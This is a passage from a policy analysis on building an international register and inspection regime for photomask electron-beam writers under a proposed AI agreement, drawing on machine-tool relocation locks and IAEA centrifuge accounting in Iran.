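Placement accuracy across a six-inch plate is a better criterion, because adding machines does not improve it. Adding machines may even reduce accuracy, since each one distorts the pattern in its own way. The limit should be looser than the 2.7 nanometres a commercial chipmaker would want, because a government that tolerated low yields could use a less accurate writer. A limit of around 10 nanometres would leave some margin and still exclude a laboratory machine that only just met Tsinghua's specification.

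An inspector could check the figure by having the machine write a test plate and measuring the result. An owner might deliberately misadjust the machine beforehand, so the inspector should also ask for the maker's specification and the machine's delivery test results.

Governments could instead adopt the technical thresholds that export controls already set for mask-making equipment. Those controls also cover some research machines. EHangzhou reports that the controls had prevented the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang Lab from buying machines similar to Xizhi. A register that applied the same thresholds to all electron-beam machines would therefore probably include many universities.

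That would be a bearable nuisance if universities only had to report owning a machine. Peking University already publishes its machine's specifications, opening hours and manager's telephone number. Checking every pattern students write would take much more work and would rarely find anything. Setting the limit too high would be more dangerous, because one overlooked machine might be enough to supply a secret plant.

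The limit also shouldn't rise as the industry's best machines improve, because a secret 7-nanometre plant would not need leading-edge masks. Trojer and colleagues at IMS write that single-beam and VSB writers have reached fundamental limits in productivity and in how faithfully they reproduce a pattern, but IMS sells the machines that replace them and so has an interest in that claim.

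## How machine tools and centrifuges have been tracked

A register of mask writers would follow earlier attempts to track individual industrial machines. Since 2007, some machine tool makers have fitted locks that stop a machine from working after someone moves it. From 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted Iran's uranium centrifuges and their main parts.

### Why machine-tool makers began fitting locks

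A machine tool cuts or grinds metal into precise shapes, usually under computer control. The same lathe can make parts for a gearbox or a missile, and the most precise machines can make parts for centrifuges. Governments therefore restrict exports of the better machine tools, but a legal first buyer can still resell one.

In late 2003 or early 2004, IAEA inspectors found a precision measuring device made by the Japanese company Mitutoyo at a site of Libya's abandoned nuclear weapons programme. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, a Japanese court sentenced four former Mitutoyo executives in June 2007 for illegal transfers, and the government imposed export bans lasting three years in all.

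That December, the machine-tool maker Yamazaki Mazak said it was fitting relocation detectors to every new machine. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007) explains that the owner must enter a passcode whenever the machine is installed or moved, and Mazak issues a new code each time. Mazak admitted that this might put off some customers. The magazine's commentary, *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, noted that builders had previously had no control over their machines in the resale market.

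Japan's trade ministry encouraged the use of relocation detectors on machine tools. Buyers of controlled machine tools normally promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. In a November 2009 notice, the ministry let owners skip this step for moves within the same country if the machine had a detector and its ownership and right of use stayed the same. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the detector would register a move to another factory, another building on the same site, or even another floor.

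In March 2014 the ministry went further and required detectors on controlled machines that dealers in many countries wanted to hold in stock, before they had a final customer. In a 2015 request to the ministry, the industry body CISTEC objected that the extra cost would make small lathes uncompetitive, and that companies without service staff abroad had to send someone from Japan just to enter a password. Neither problem would matter much for mask writers. A similar device would add very little to the price of a machine that costs many millions of dollars, and NuFlare already has engineers near its customers.

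### What the maker checks before unlocking

Under the 2009 rules, the manufacturer keeps the password and must ask the exporter before releasing it. The exporter then checks whether the owner has broken its promises about how it would use the machine.

The German-Japanese maker DMG MORI describes a more elaborate check in *Export Control*. Its staff first register the coordinates of the machine's intended site and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading beside the machine and compares it with the registered coordinates. The machine stays locked if the owner has moved it without permission.

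DMG MORI says there that all its machines have these devices, but in an August 2024 statement it said it was still "expanding" their installation. Both could be true if new machines come with a lock and the company is adding locks to old ones, but an inspector would want to know which machines, by serial number, have one.

A GPS reading only proves where a machine is on the day of the visit, so manufacturers rely partly on their own staff to find out what happens afterwards. In *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) advises staff who visit a factory for some other reason to check whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it has the same owner and user. It also advises them to ask whether the machine is used for military work and whether another company in the building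 does such work. A service engineer at a mask shop could answer nearly all of these questions without seeing a customer's pattern.

JMTBA's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) asks owners to contact the supplier before they move, sell, export or scrap a machine. It also asks them to do so if they lose the machine through bankruptcy, move it to escape a disaster, or receive a government order to relocate it. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) says that an owner who does not do this may be unable to buy another Japanese machine or get service for the ones it already has.

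Many owners evidently break their end-user promises anyway. In a joint request of October 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC acknowledged that machine tools accounted for nearly all the broken promises the ministry dealt with. They asked the ministry not to count a case as a breach if the detector had worked. Under their proposal, the exporter would send photographs of the whole machine, the locked control screen and the serial number, and the ministry would treat the case as an ordinary request for consent. They argued that a locked machine can't cut metal and so poses no security risk.

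That is reasonable as long as the lock works. A determined owner might bypass it by replacing the control computer, which is feasible for many machine tools because companies such as Japan's FANUC sell control systems separately. Replacing the computer would be much harder on a mask writer, whose control system is far more specialised.

### Machines that reached Russia

These arrangements have worked poorly against Russia's arms industry since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Insider's *Yen don't stink* found from customs records that shipments to Russia of machines and parts made by the Japanese company Tsugami rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024. Most came through China. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used, so middlemen were mainly diverting new machines.

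According to Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, a Japanese investigation later found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies (Prots, 2025, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*). About 30 had turned up in Russia, and Vlasiuk said nobody could switch them off remotely. The Japanese government told Tsugami to drop the middlemen and stop supporting its machines in Russia. Tsugami knew who had bought the machines, but not where nine-tenths of the missing ones had gone.

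Used machine tools also reach Russia. In *Arming the Enemy*, Morozova, Możański and Popovych (2026) found that machine tools built at DMG MORI's factory in Poland had gone from Türkiye to Russia in at least 48 shipments. Posing as a Russian military supplier, the reporters asked a Turkish broker for one of the factory's lathes. He told them that new machines had become riskier to import, then offered a barely used one. DMG MORI denied any part in illegal exports but said it could not rule out third parties buying and exporting its machines.

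These cases are better evidence of how many machines have locks than of how well the locks work. A lock like Mazak's would have required a code from the manufacturer when the machine was installed in Russia. Either the diverted machines had no such lock, or their new owners got around it, or some of them don't run. Customs records don't show which. In *War Machine* (2024), C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, infers from the continuing imports of used machines that many makers don't fit locks at the factory. A lack of locks seems the most likely explanation, though C4ADS did not inspect the machines.

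Ukraine's military intelligence agency similarly wants compulsory inspections by manufacturers and compulsory GPS systems that prevent unauthorised use, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Exposes German, Japanese, and Other Tech Still Powering Russia’s War Machine*.

Locks on whole machines would not cover their parts. At a Moscow trade fair in 2026, a Chinese company under European Union sanctions showed a machine tool with a FANUC control system. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* could not establish how the company had obtained the control system or when FANUC had made it. Someone could similarly take an amplifier or a stage from an old mask writer and build it into a machine that no manufacturer had delivered.

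Unlike an investigation, a lock doesn't depend on help from the country where the machine is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Shenyang Machine Tools Company* (2025) describes a case in which the evidence suggested that some officials at a Chinese company knew controlled machine tools were going to North Korea. A European government wanted to investigate, but China refused to cooperate. If the manufacturer had controlled the passcode, it could at least have refused to start the machines.

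### Nuclear sites that inspectors missed

Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Its most influential failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the declared research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a nuclear weapon in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

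Baker notes that every weapons programme the older checks missed was exposed or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because a war interrupted Iraq's programme.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA has offered to states since 1997. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear industry and makes it politically easier for inspectors to ask to visit a suspicious site. Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol was in force, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record.

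The protocol also requires governments to report each export of items on an agreed list, including centrifuges and their specially designed parts. Each report gives the item, the quantity, the export date and the intended place of use in the importing country. The IAEA can then ask the importing government to confirm these details. Governments must also declare where on their territory companies make centrifuge rotors or assemble centrifuges.

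When two governments report the same shipment, it is harder for either to conceal, but the reports are slow. They are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so inspectors might wait five months to hear about something shipped on the first day of a quarter. A secret programme that set up a mask writer as quickly as Guanshi did could finish its first mask set at about the time the report reached the inspectors.

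The list covers parts designed for centrifuges but not the general-purpose machine tools that make them, so a country that builds its own centrifuges can leave few traces in export reports. Iran built its own, so the 2015 agreement had to monitor production inside the country.

### Counting centrifuges and rotors in Iran

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall cylinder called a rotor to separate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the heavier kind. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before its 2015 agreement with six world powers. For ten years, the agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, all an early model and all at the Natanz plant. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, an underground site, but could not enrich uranium.

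Iran put most of its remaining centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and had to replace failed machines from that stock. It could resume making the early model only if the stock fell to 500. Iran therefore could not cite a failed centrifuge as a reason to build a new one while it had thousands of spares.

The agreement's negotiators also had to deal with centrifuges that might never reach a declared plant, so they chose to track rotor tubes and bellows, the thin flexible joints that connect the tubes in some models. Iran had to give the IAEA a starting inventory, report every change, and let inspectors count and number the parts. It also had to declare the machines that shaped the tubes, and the IAEA could monitor those machines with cameras and seals. This monitoring was supposed to last 20 years.

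In simplified form, inspectors could then calculate

missing rotors = starting stock + rotors made since − rotors accounted for

where the last term includes rotors in working centrifuges, in storage and among verified scrap. A hidden centrifuge would leave the total one rotor short, even if inspectors had no idea where to look for it.

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and withdrew the IAEA's extra access. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings, and in June 2022 it had 27 of the cameras removed. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and count the centrifuges installed there. They no longer knew how many rotors Iran was making, so they couldn't tell how many centrifuges might be elsewhere.

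The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it. New cameras would have shown what Iran made from then on, but inspectors would have had to rely on Iran's own records for the missing period. The gap became more serious in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. How quickly Iran could rebuild depended partly on its stock of spare centrifuges, which nobody outside the country had counted for more than four years.

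### What carries over to mask writers

| | Machine tools | Centrifuges | Mask writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Very many | A few countries; Iran builds its own | Three main suppliers and a few smaller ones |
| Size and mobility | Often movable by truck | Small enough to hide in a warehouse | Large; needs a clean, stable room and careful setting up |
| Need for the maker | Often low | None for a country that builds its own | High for a commercial shop, lower for one secret job |
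| Civilian use | Factories of every kind | Fuel for power stations | Masks for every kind of chip |
| What is secret | Customers' part designs | The machine's design | Customers' chip designs |

Mask writers' biggest advantage over machine tools, for tracking, is that few companies make them. JMTBA's *工作機械 2026年3月号* (2026) lists 113 member companies in Japan alone, although some make parts or instruments rather than complete machines. A machine-tool buyer who dislikes one maker's lock can buy from another. If NuFlare, JEOL and IMS all fitted locks, someone who wanted an unlocked writer for advanced masks would have few sources besides the second-hand market.

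JEOL is on that member list, but membership is not evidence that it locks its mask writers. The idea of locking them is therefore borrowed from machine tools. A lock should be easier to enforce on mask writers than on machine tools, because the owner would probably want the maker's engineers to set up the writer again after a move anyway. But someone would have to add locks to roughly 300 writers already in use or storage, including old ones whose owners no longer call the maker. A lock also wouldn't stop an owner from using a writer in its declared shop to make masks for a hidden plant.

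Rotor accounting would apply best to the blanking plates in multi-beam writers. Inspectors would have an advantage they lacked in Iran, because IMS and NuFlare have their own records of the plates they made, outside the inspected country's control. For a Chinese-made writer, inspectors would need access to the factory from the start, as they did in Iran.

Protecting secrets would be harder than in nuclear inspections. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is without learning how the centrifuge works, and a cloth wiped over a surface may pick up particles that reveal past enrichment. The pattern a mask writer produces is itself the customer's secret, and there may be no physical trace of it once the mask has left the shop. Agreeing to disclose locations should be easier. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United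 States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

Inspectors would also have less room for error with mask writers than with centrifuges. Iran's early centrifuges were slow enough that it takes thousands of them about a year to enrich uranium for one bomb. If inspectors lost track of 20, their records would be incomplete, but the missing machines probably wouldn't amount to a secret bomb programme. A single missing mask writer could be enough to supply an entire chip plant with masks.

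## A register of mask writers under an AI agreement

Inspectors would have to keep track of every mask writer, so a register would have to be stricter than the rules in most proposed AI agreements. Several proposals include some monitoring of chip-making machines, but none of the provisions described below mentions mask writers, so the drafters of a register would have to adapt rules meant for scanners and AI chips.

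### What existing proposals say about chip-making machines

Baker describes the most detailed scheme, in which governments would report the location, technical specifications and identifying number of every machine that makes cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors would search declared chip plants for extra machines, compare the buildings with their plans to look for secret rooms, check the plants' purchases, and oversee the destruction of old machines. They might also monitor the gates of the few companies that supply the most specialised equipment. Baker presents this as an illustration of how methods from nuclear arms control could work, not as a recommendation, and he does not say which machines he means.

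The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. It gives lithography as one example and leaves the full list to an annex. A mask writer makes masks rather than chips, so governments could argue about whether the definition covers it.

If mask writers count, every sale within or between member countries needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If they count only as equipment for other advanced chips, members can trade them freely. Since one writer can make masks for both kinds of chip, the annex should name mask writers explicitly. The draft also calls for monitoring "key inputs to chip production". Masks would fit naturally in that category, but the draft's commentary gives EUV scanners as the example.

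Other proposals also concentrate on scanners. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a chip plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Counting mask writers would not give a similar estimate, because a single mask writer can supply a plant of almost any size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that key facilities in the chip supply chain register with a central authority and that companies document each transfer of components. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track the major inputs, "from raw materials to EUV machines". The paper rates such tracking as moderately feasible within one to three years and leaves the details to future work. *Verification for International AI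 Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also recommends records of custody along the supply chain and names ASML and TSMC as the main choke points.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two would control exports of chip-making equipment and three would inspect chip plants. These measures could reveal a lot about a plant's scanners but still miss the mask shop that supplies the plant.

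### Compiling the list

The register would begin with two separate lists. NuFlare, JEOL, IMS and the smaller makers would hand over their shipment records, with each machine's serial number, exact model, first buyer, delivery address and latest known service visit. Owners would declare every writer accurate enough to meet the technical threshold, including broken and stored ones. They should do this without seeing the makers' lists, because an owner who knew that a machine was missing from the maker's records could safely leave it out.

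Inspectors would then match the lists by serial number, because matching the totals would not be enough. A shop could hide a NuFlare writer that appeared in the records, declare an old Hitachi one that did not, and leave the total unchanged.

Suppose the makers list 340 machines, owners declare 300 of them, and inspectors find good evidence that 25 others were scrapped. That leaves 15 machines to trace by serial number, and inspectors can question the first buyer of each.

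Inspectors would also have to see the declared machines, and they couldn't save much work by visiting a random sample. Baker gives a formula for the number of random checks needed to find a violation, which for a single round of checks is

checks = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M / N)

where p is the chance of finding at least one bad item, M is the number of bad items and N is the total. To have a 90 percent chance of finding one of 10,000 misused AI chips among 2.5 billion, inspectors would check about 580,000, or 0.02 percent. To find one missing writer among 300, they would need about 690 checks, more than twice the number of machines, because the formula allows them to pick the same one again. They might as well visit them all.

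Inspecting the registered mask writers would be manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Visiting each of 300 writers four times a year would take at most 1,200 inspections, and fewer in practice because large mask shops have several machines in one building.

On the first visit, inspectors would photograph the mask writer, confirm its model, and attach a numbered tag and tamper-evident seals like those the IAEA uses. On a working machine, they would have to seal joints that engineers seldom open, because a seal on the electron gun would break whenever someone replaced the cathode. On an idle machine, they could seal the gun or remove a vital part such as the blanking plate. The maker could add a relocation detector like those on some machine tools.

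China might suspect that NuFlare or IMS was building unrecorded machines for a friendly government. Inspectors could check for this by monitoring the gates of the makers' factories. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed inspectors at certain former missile factories to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Mask writers are also large, and their makers probably ship no more than a few dozen a year, so a small team could check every one.

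### One machine from delivery to scrap

Suppose a maker delivers multi-beam writer number 204 to an independent mask shop in 2028. Over the next 15 years, several people who do not work for the shop would report on the same machine.

| Year | Event | Records that should agree | Discrepancy that would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Delivery | Maker's shipment report, customs declarations, owner's declaration | The writer left the factory but no owner declared it |
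| 2031 | New blanking plate | Service report, number of the returned plate | The returned plate came from a different writer |
| 2034 | Move to another building | Owner's notice, inspectors' record of the seals, maker's set-up visit | A broken seal without a notice |
| 2037 | Sale to a shop abroad | Reports from both owners, customs declarations | The seller reports a sale but the buyer reports nothing |
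| 2040 | Breakdown and storage | Owner's report, seal on the electron gun | The owner orders cathodes for a machine that is supposedly idle |
| 2043 | Scrapping | Destruction certificate, list of salvaged parts | A part missing from the list turns up in another writer |

The risk of losing track of a writer is highest when it is sold abroad. If the seller reported that writer 204 left on 3 March and the buyer had not declared it by the end of the month, inspectors would first ask for the shipping papers. Most such alarms would have innocent explanations, such as a crate held at customs or a typing error. If the buyer claimed that the deal had fallen through and nobody could produce the machine, the maker would stop supplying parts for it and inspectors would ask to visit its last known address.

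Inspectors would have to act within days, because one writer needs only about two months to make a full set of masks. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, approval of the move, and a chance for inspectors to watch it. A similar rule would suit mask writers.

A discrepancy would also help governments act on secret intelligence. Harack and colleagues describe a common dilemma in which a state learns of a violation but keeps quiet because an accusation might expose its source. If writer 204 had gone missing from the register, that state could cite the discrepancy to request an inspection without revealing its intelligence.

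Retirement rules written for chips would need changing for mask writers. Baker suggests that old AI chips could be stored until they are obsolete, instead of inspectors watching their destruction. This would be a poor rule for mask writers, because a secret plant could use one that commercial shops had abandoned years earlier. Scher and colleagues would forbid owners to salvage parts from scrapped chips without permission. For mask writers, inspectors should probably grant that permission fairly freely, since honest owners of old machines depend on second-hand parts. Inspectors should still record each amplifier and stage removed. They would then watch the destruction of the rest, and the maker would take back the blanking plate.

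### Checking what a writer writes

None of this would show whether a declared shop was making masks for an undeclared plant. Inspecting the mask patterns is the most direct check, but also the one chipmakers would resist most.

In *Mebes Data Verification*, Garg, Saxena and Kumar (2012), engineers at the chipmaker Freescale, explain that a chip's design team passes its database to a mask preparation team, which corrects and adjusts it to produce the data for every mask. Someone who copied that data would have the layout of the whole chip, layer by layer, so inspectors need checks that reveal as little of the pattern as possible.

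| Check | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | How a shop might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job counts | Number of masks and who ordered them | The patterns | Delete a job or invent an order |
| Running hours | How long the writer worked | Patterns and customers | Claim that honest masks took longer |
| Blank-to-mask accounting | Where each plate went | The patterns | Use plates from outside the accounts |
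| Pattern fingerprints | Whether a pattern is declared, and how often the shop wrote it | The patterns | Declare a false purpose for the chip |

Job counts are the easiest to collect. Compugraphics' *Verifying Your Data*, a mask maker's guide for its customers, explains that the company starts on an order once it has the design data, technical instructions and payment details. The company encourages customers to approve the final data before it makes the mask. An ordinary job therefore leaves records with both the mask maker and the customer, and inspectors could compare these with the mask writer's log. But job counts can be sensitive, since a rival may infer from a large order for advanced masks that a new chip is coming. Inspectors could keep customers' names sealed unless the counts didn't match.

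A sealed meter on a mask writer could record how many hours the beam spent exposing plates, which would reveal a job that someone had deleted from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for data centres, where sensors would measure quantities such as power use and inspectors would check that the declared work accounted for them.

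The meter would work best on multi-beam machines, whose writing time does not depend on how intricate the pattern is. If a writer needs 8.7 hours per mask, 870 hours of writing means about 100 masks. With a VSB writer, a shop could hide extra work by exaggerating how intricate its declared masks were. In a busy shop with ten writers, one illicit mask set would add only about 1.5 percent to the hours, which a small exaggeration would hide. On a single writer that was busy a quarter of the time, as Guanshi's first electron-beam machine may have been, the same set would add about 40 percent.

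For most shops, the best routine check would be to account for the plates. If the makers of blanks engraved a number on each one, inspectors could calculate

missing plates = blanks received − masks delivered − rejects kept − blanks in stock

The plate accounts should balance exactly, because inspectors can count individual plates. The count would have to include plates for laser writers. Otherwise, a mask shop could record plates used in electron-beam writers as plates for laser writers.

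This check would also work against a shop that recorded illicit masks as rejects. If the shop with ten writers hid a secret set this way, it would list about 374 rejects for the year, but 70 of them would be at the hidden plant. By Baker's formula, inspectors who asked to see a dozen rejects chosen at random would have a better than 90 percent chance of picking at least one that the shop could not produce. They could read each plate's number through a window in its case without seeing the pattern.

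For this to work, shops would have to keep their rejects until an inspection, and the numbers would have to be hard to forge. Inspectors would also need to find the delivered masks at the declared chip plants, because a shop could otherwise list illicit masks as deliveries. Even then, a government could get blanks from a maker outside the system, or perhaps clean and recoat old plates.

A cryptographic hash of each mask's data file would let inspectors identify the pattern, which plate numbers can't do. The hash is a short number calculated from the file. Changing a single line in the pattern gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the pattern from the hash. If each writer reported the hash of every mask it wrote, inspectors could compare these with the hashes that customers had declared. They would also notice if a shop wrote the same pattern five times when the customer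 had ordered three copies.

This has two problems. First, a shop could make a copy look like a new design by moving one harmless line, so the customer would have to sign for each hash and show that it had the mask. Second, a hash doesn't show what a chip does, so a government could declare the design of its secret AI chip as a phone processor and the hash would still match.

To catch that lie, a person or a machine has to examine the pattern. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival governments have each checked and that can run calculations on secret data without revealing it. It could compare a mask set with the declared design and report only whether they matched. The technology is not ready for this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list a closely related task, checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its design code, among the open research problems.

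Inspectors might be able to use a physical fingerprint to confirm that a mask at a declared chip plant is the one the mask shop delivered. In the patent *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, Karve, Muthinti and colleagues describe a similar check, which lets a customer be sure that the manufacturer did not use the wrong mask or alter it.

For now, an agreement could reasonably rely on plate accounts, supported by job counts and running hours, while engineers tested fingerprints in a few willing shops. A person would look at a pattern only if plates were missing and the shop could not explain why. That person should not work for a rival chipmaker or its government. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral outside verifiers to check that nobody has tampered with chips during manufacture, and the same organisations could also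 inspect the patterns.

Some chipmakers would still object that any inspector in a mask shop is a risk. Harack and colleagues answer a similar objection about data centres by pointing out that inspectors would see little beyond the building and hardware they came to see. That is mostly true of a mask shop too, although the choice of mask-inspection machines or the layout of a production line might interest a competitor. Owners could cover equipment that was not being inspected.

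### What governments and companies would gain or risk

Japan and Austria would have to agree to the register first, because the main makers of mask writers are there. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, neither would have an automatic vote on the Executive Council, while the United States and China could each block a sale from NuFlare to a Korean chipmaker. The draft allows the council to admit other countries with particular leverage over AI development. Japan has a strong claim to such a seat, and Austria could ask for at least a say in decisions about mask writers. In return for cooperating, both could ask for one agreed set of rules on sales and service, instead of the unilateral American demands that the Dutch government has resisted over ASML.

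The makers would gain a steadier service business, because owners would need official parts to keep their machines in good standing. But the makers could lose some sales, and the draft treaty also restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication. If read broadly, this restriction could stop NuFlare and IMS from developing better mask writers, which is how they compete. Both companies would probably want an exemption or compensation before they opened their records.

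For large owners such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, declaring a writer would be a small burden. They would worry more about competitors learning their mask capacity, particularly since Intel and TSMC both own shares in IMS. An international inspectorate should therefore hold the combined list and show each maker only the entries for its own machines. Taiwan's status further complicates TSMC's position. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

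Chip designers have the most to lose from a leak, but they might come to like plate accounting. A mask shop that has to account for every plate would find it harder to make an unauthorised copy of a customer's masks.

China's choice would be the hardest. It would gain dependable access to parts and perhaps to new machines, and its inspectors could visit American mask shops on the same terms. Scher and colleagues intend access to chip-making equipment to be a reason to join, and their draft would normally deny it to non-members. But China would have to reveal the writers in SMIC's in-house shop and in any shop linked to Huawei, and foreign governments could use that information to target those shops with sanctions. The treaty could forbid this, but China would have reason to doubt the promise, because officials would still know what they had read, and the agreement might collapse while the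 sanctions remained.

The register's greatest benefit to the United States would probably be information about Chinese mask shops that publish nothing. In exchange, the United States would have to admit inspectors to Intel's and Micron's mask shops and accept that Chinese owners who followed the rules would keep their service contracts.

Some of this work can start before that bargain is reached. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly if they later decide to. Japan, Austria and the United States could ask the makers now to preserve their shipment and service records and deposit a sealed copy. This would cost almost nothing, reveal nothing to anyone, and protect the files on older machines before the people who understand them retire.

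### Old machines, new makers and distrust of suppliers

Old VSB writers are the most serious practical problem, because inspectors could never be sure they had found every one. An amnesty would help by letting owners declare an unrecorded machine within, say, six months without explaining how they got it. Governments could also offer to buy old writers and destroy them. Buying 50 machines at $5 million each would cost $250 million, about the price of one EUV scanner. Owners who had merely neglected their paperwork would come forward, but a government that was hiding a writer would ignore both offers. Intelligence agencies would have to find the hidden machines, though the register would leave them fewer places to look.

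New makers of mask writers would create a similar gap, especially in China. The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and governments could apply the same rule to factories that build mask writers. Inspectors would then record each machine before it left the factory. A secret factory could still escape the rule, but it would probably need years to develop a working mask writer. Better AI could shorten that time. Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable systems might find new ways to make advanced chips that bypass the existing supply chain, and perhaps masks as well. An agreement should therefore require regular reviews of which machines belong on the register.

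Chinese owners might also see NuFlare's and IMS's engineers as agents of a rival power, with some reason, since NuFlare is based in Japan, an American ally, and an American company controls IMS. The agreement could limit an engineer's report to the machine's serial number, location and condition, and the parts replaced. The owner would see and countersign the report, which would go to the inspectorate rather than to the Japanese or American government. Chinese inspectors could accompany the engineers on visits to American mask shops, where the engineers would use the same report form.

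These measures might not be enough. A government that expects a conflict with the United States may prefer machines that no foreigner touches, and a register could give it one more reason to build them. Inspectors should press for access to China's own manufacturers of mask writers at the start, while Chinese mask shops still need foreign parts and Beijing has something to gain by agreeing.
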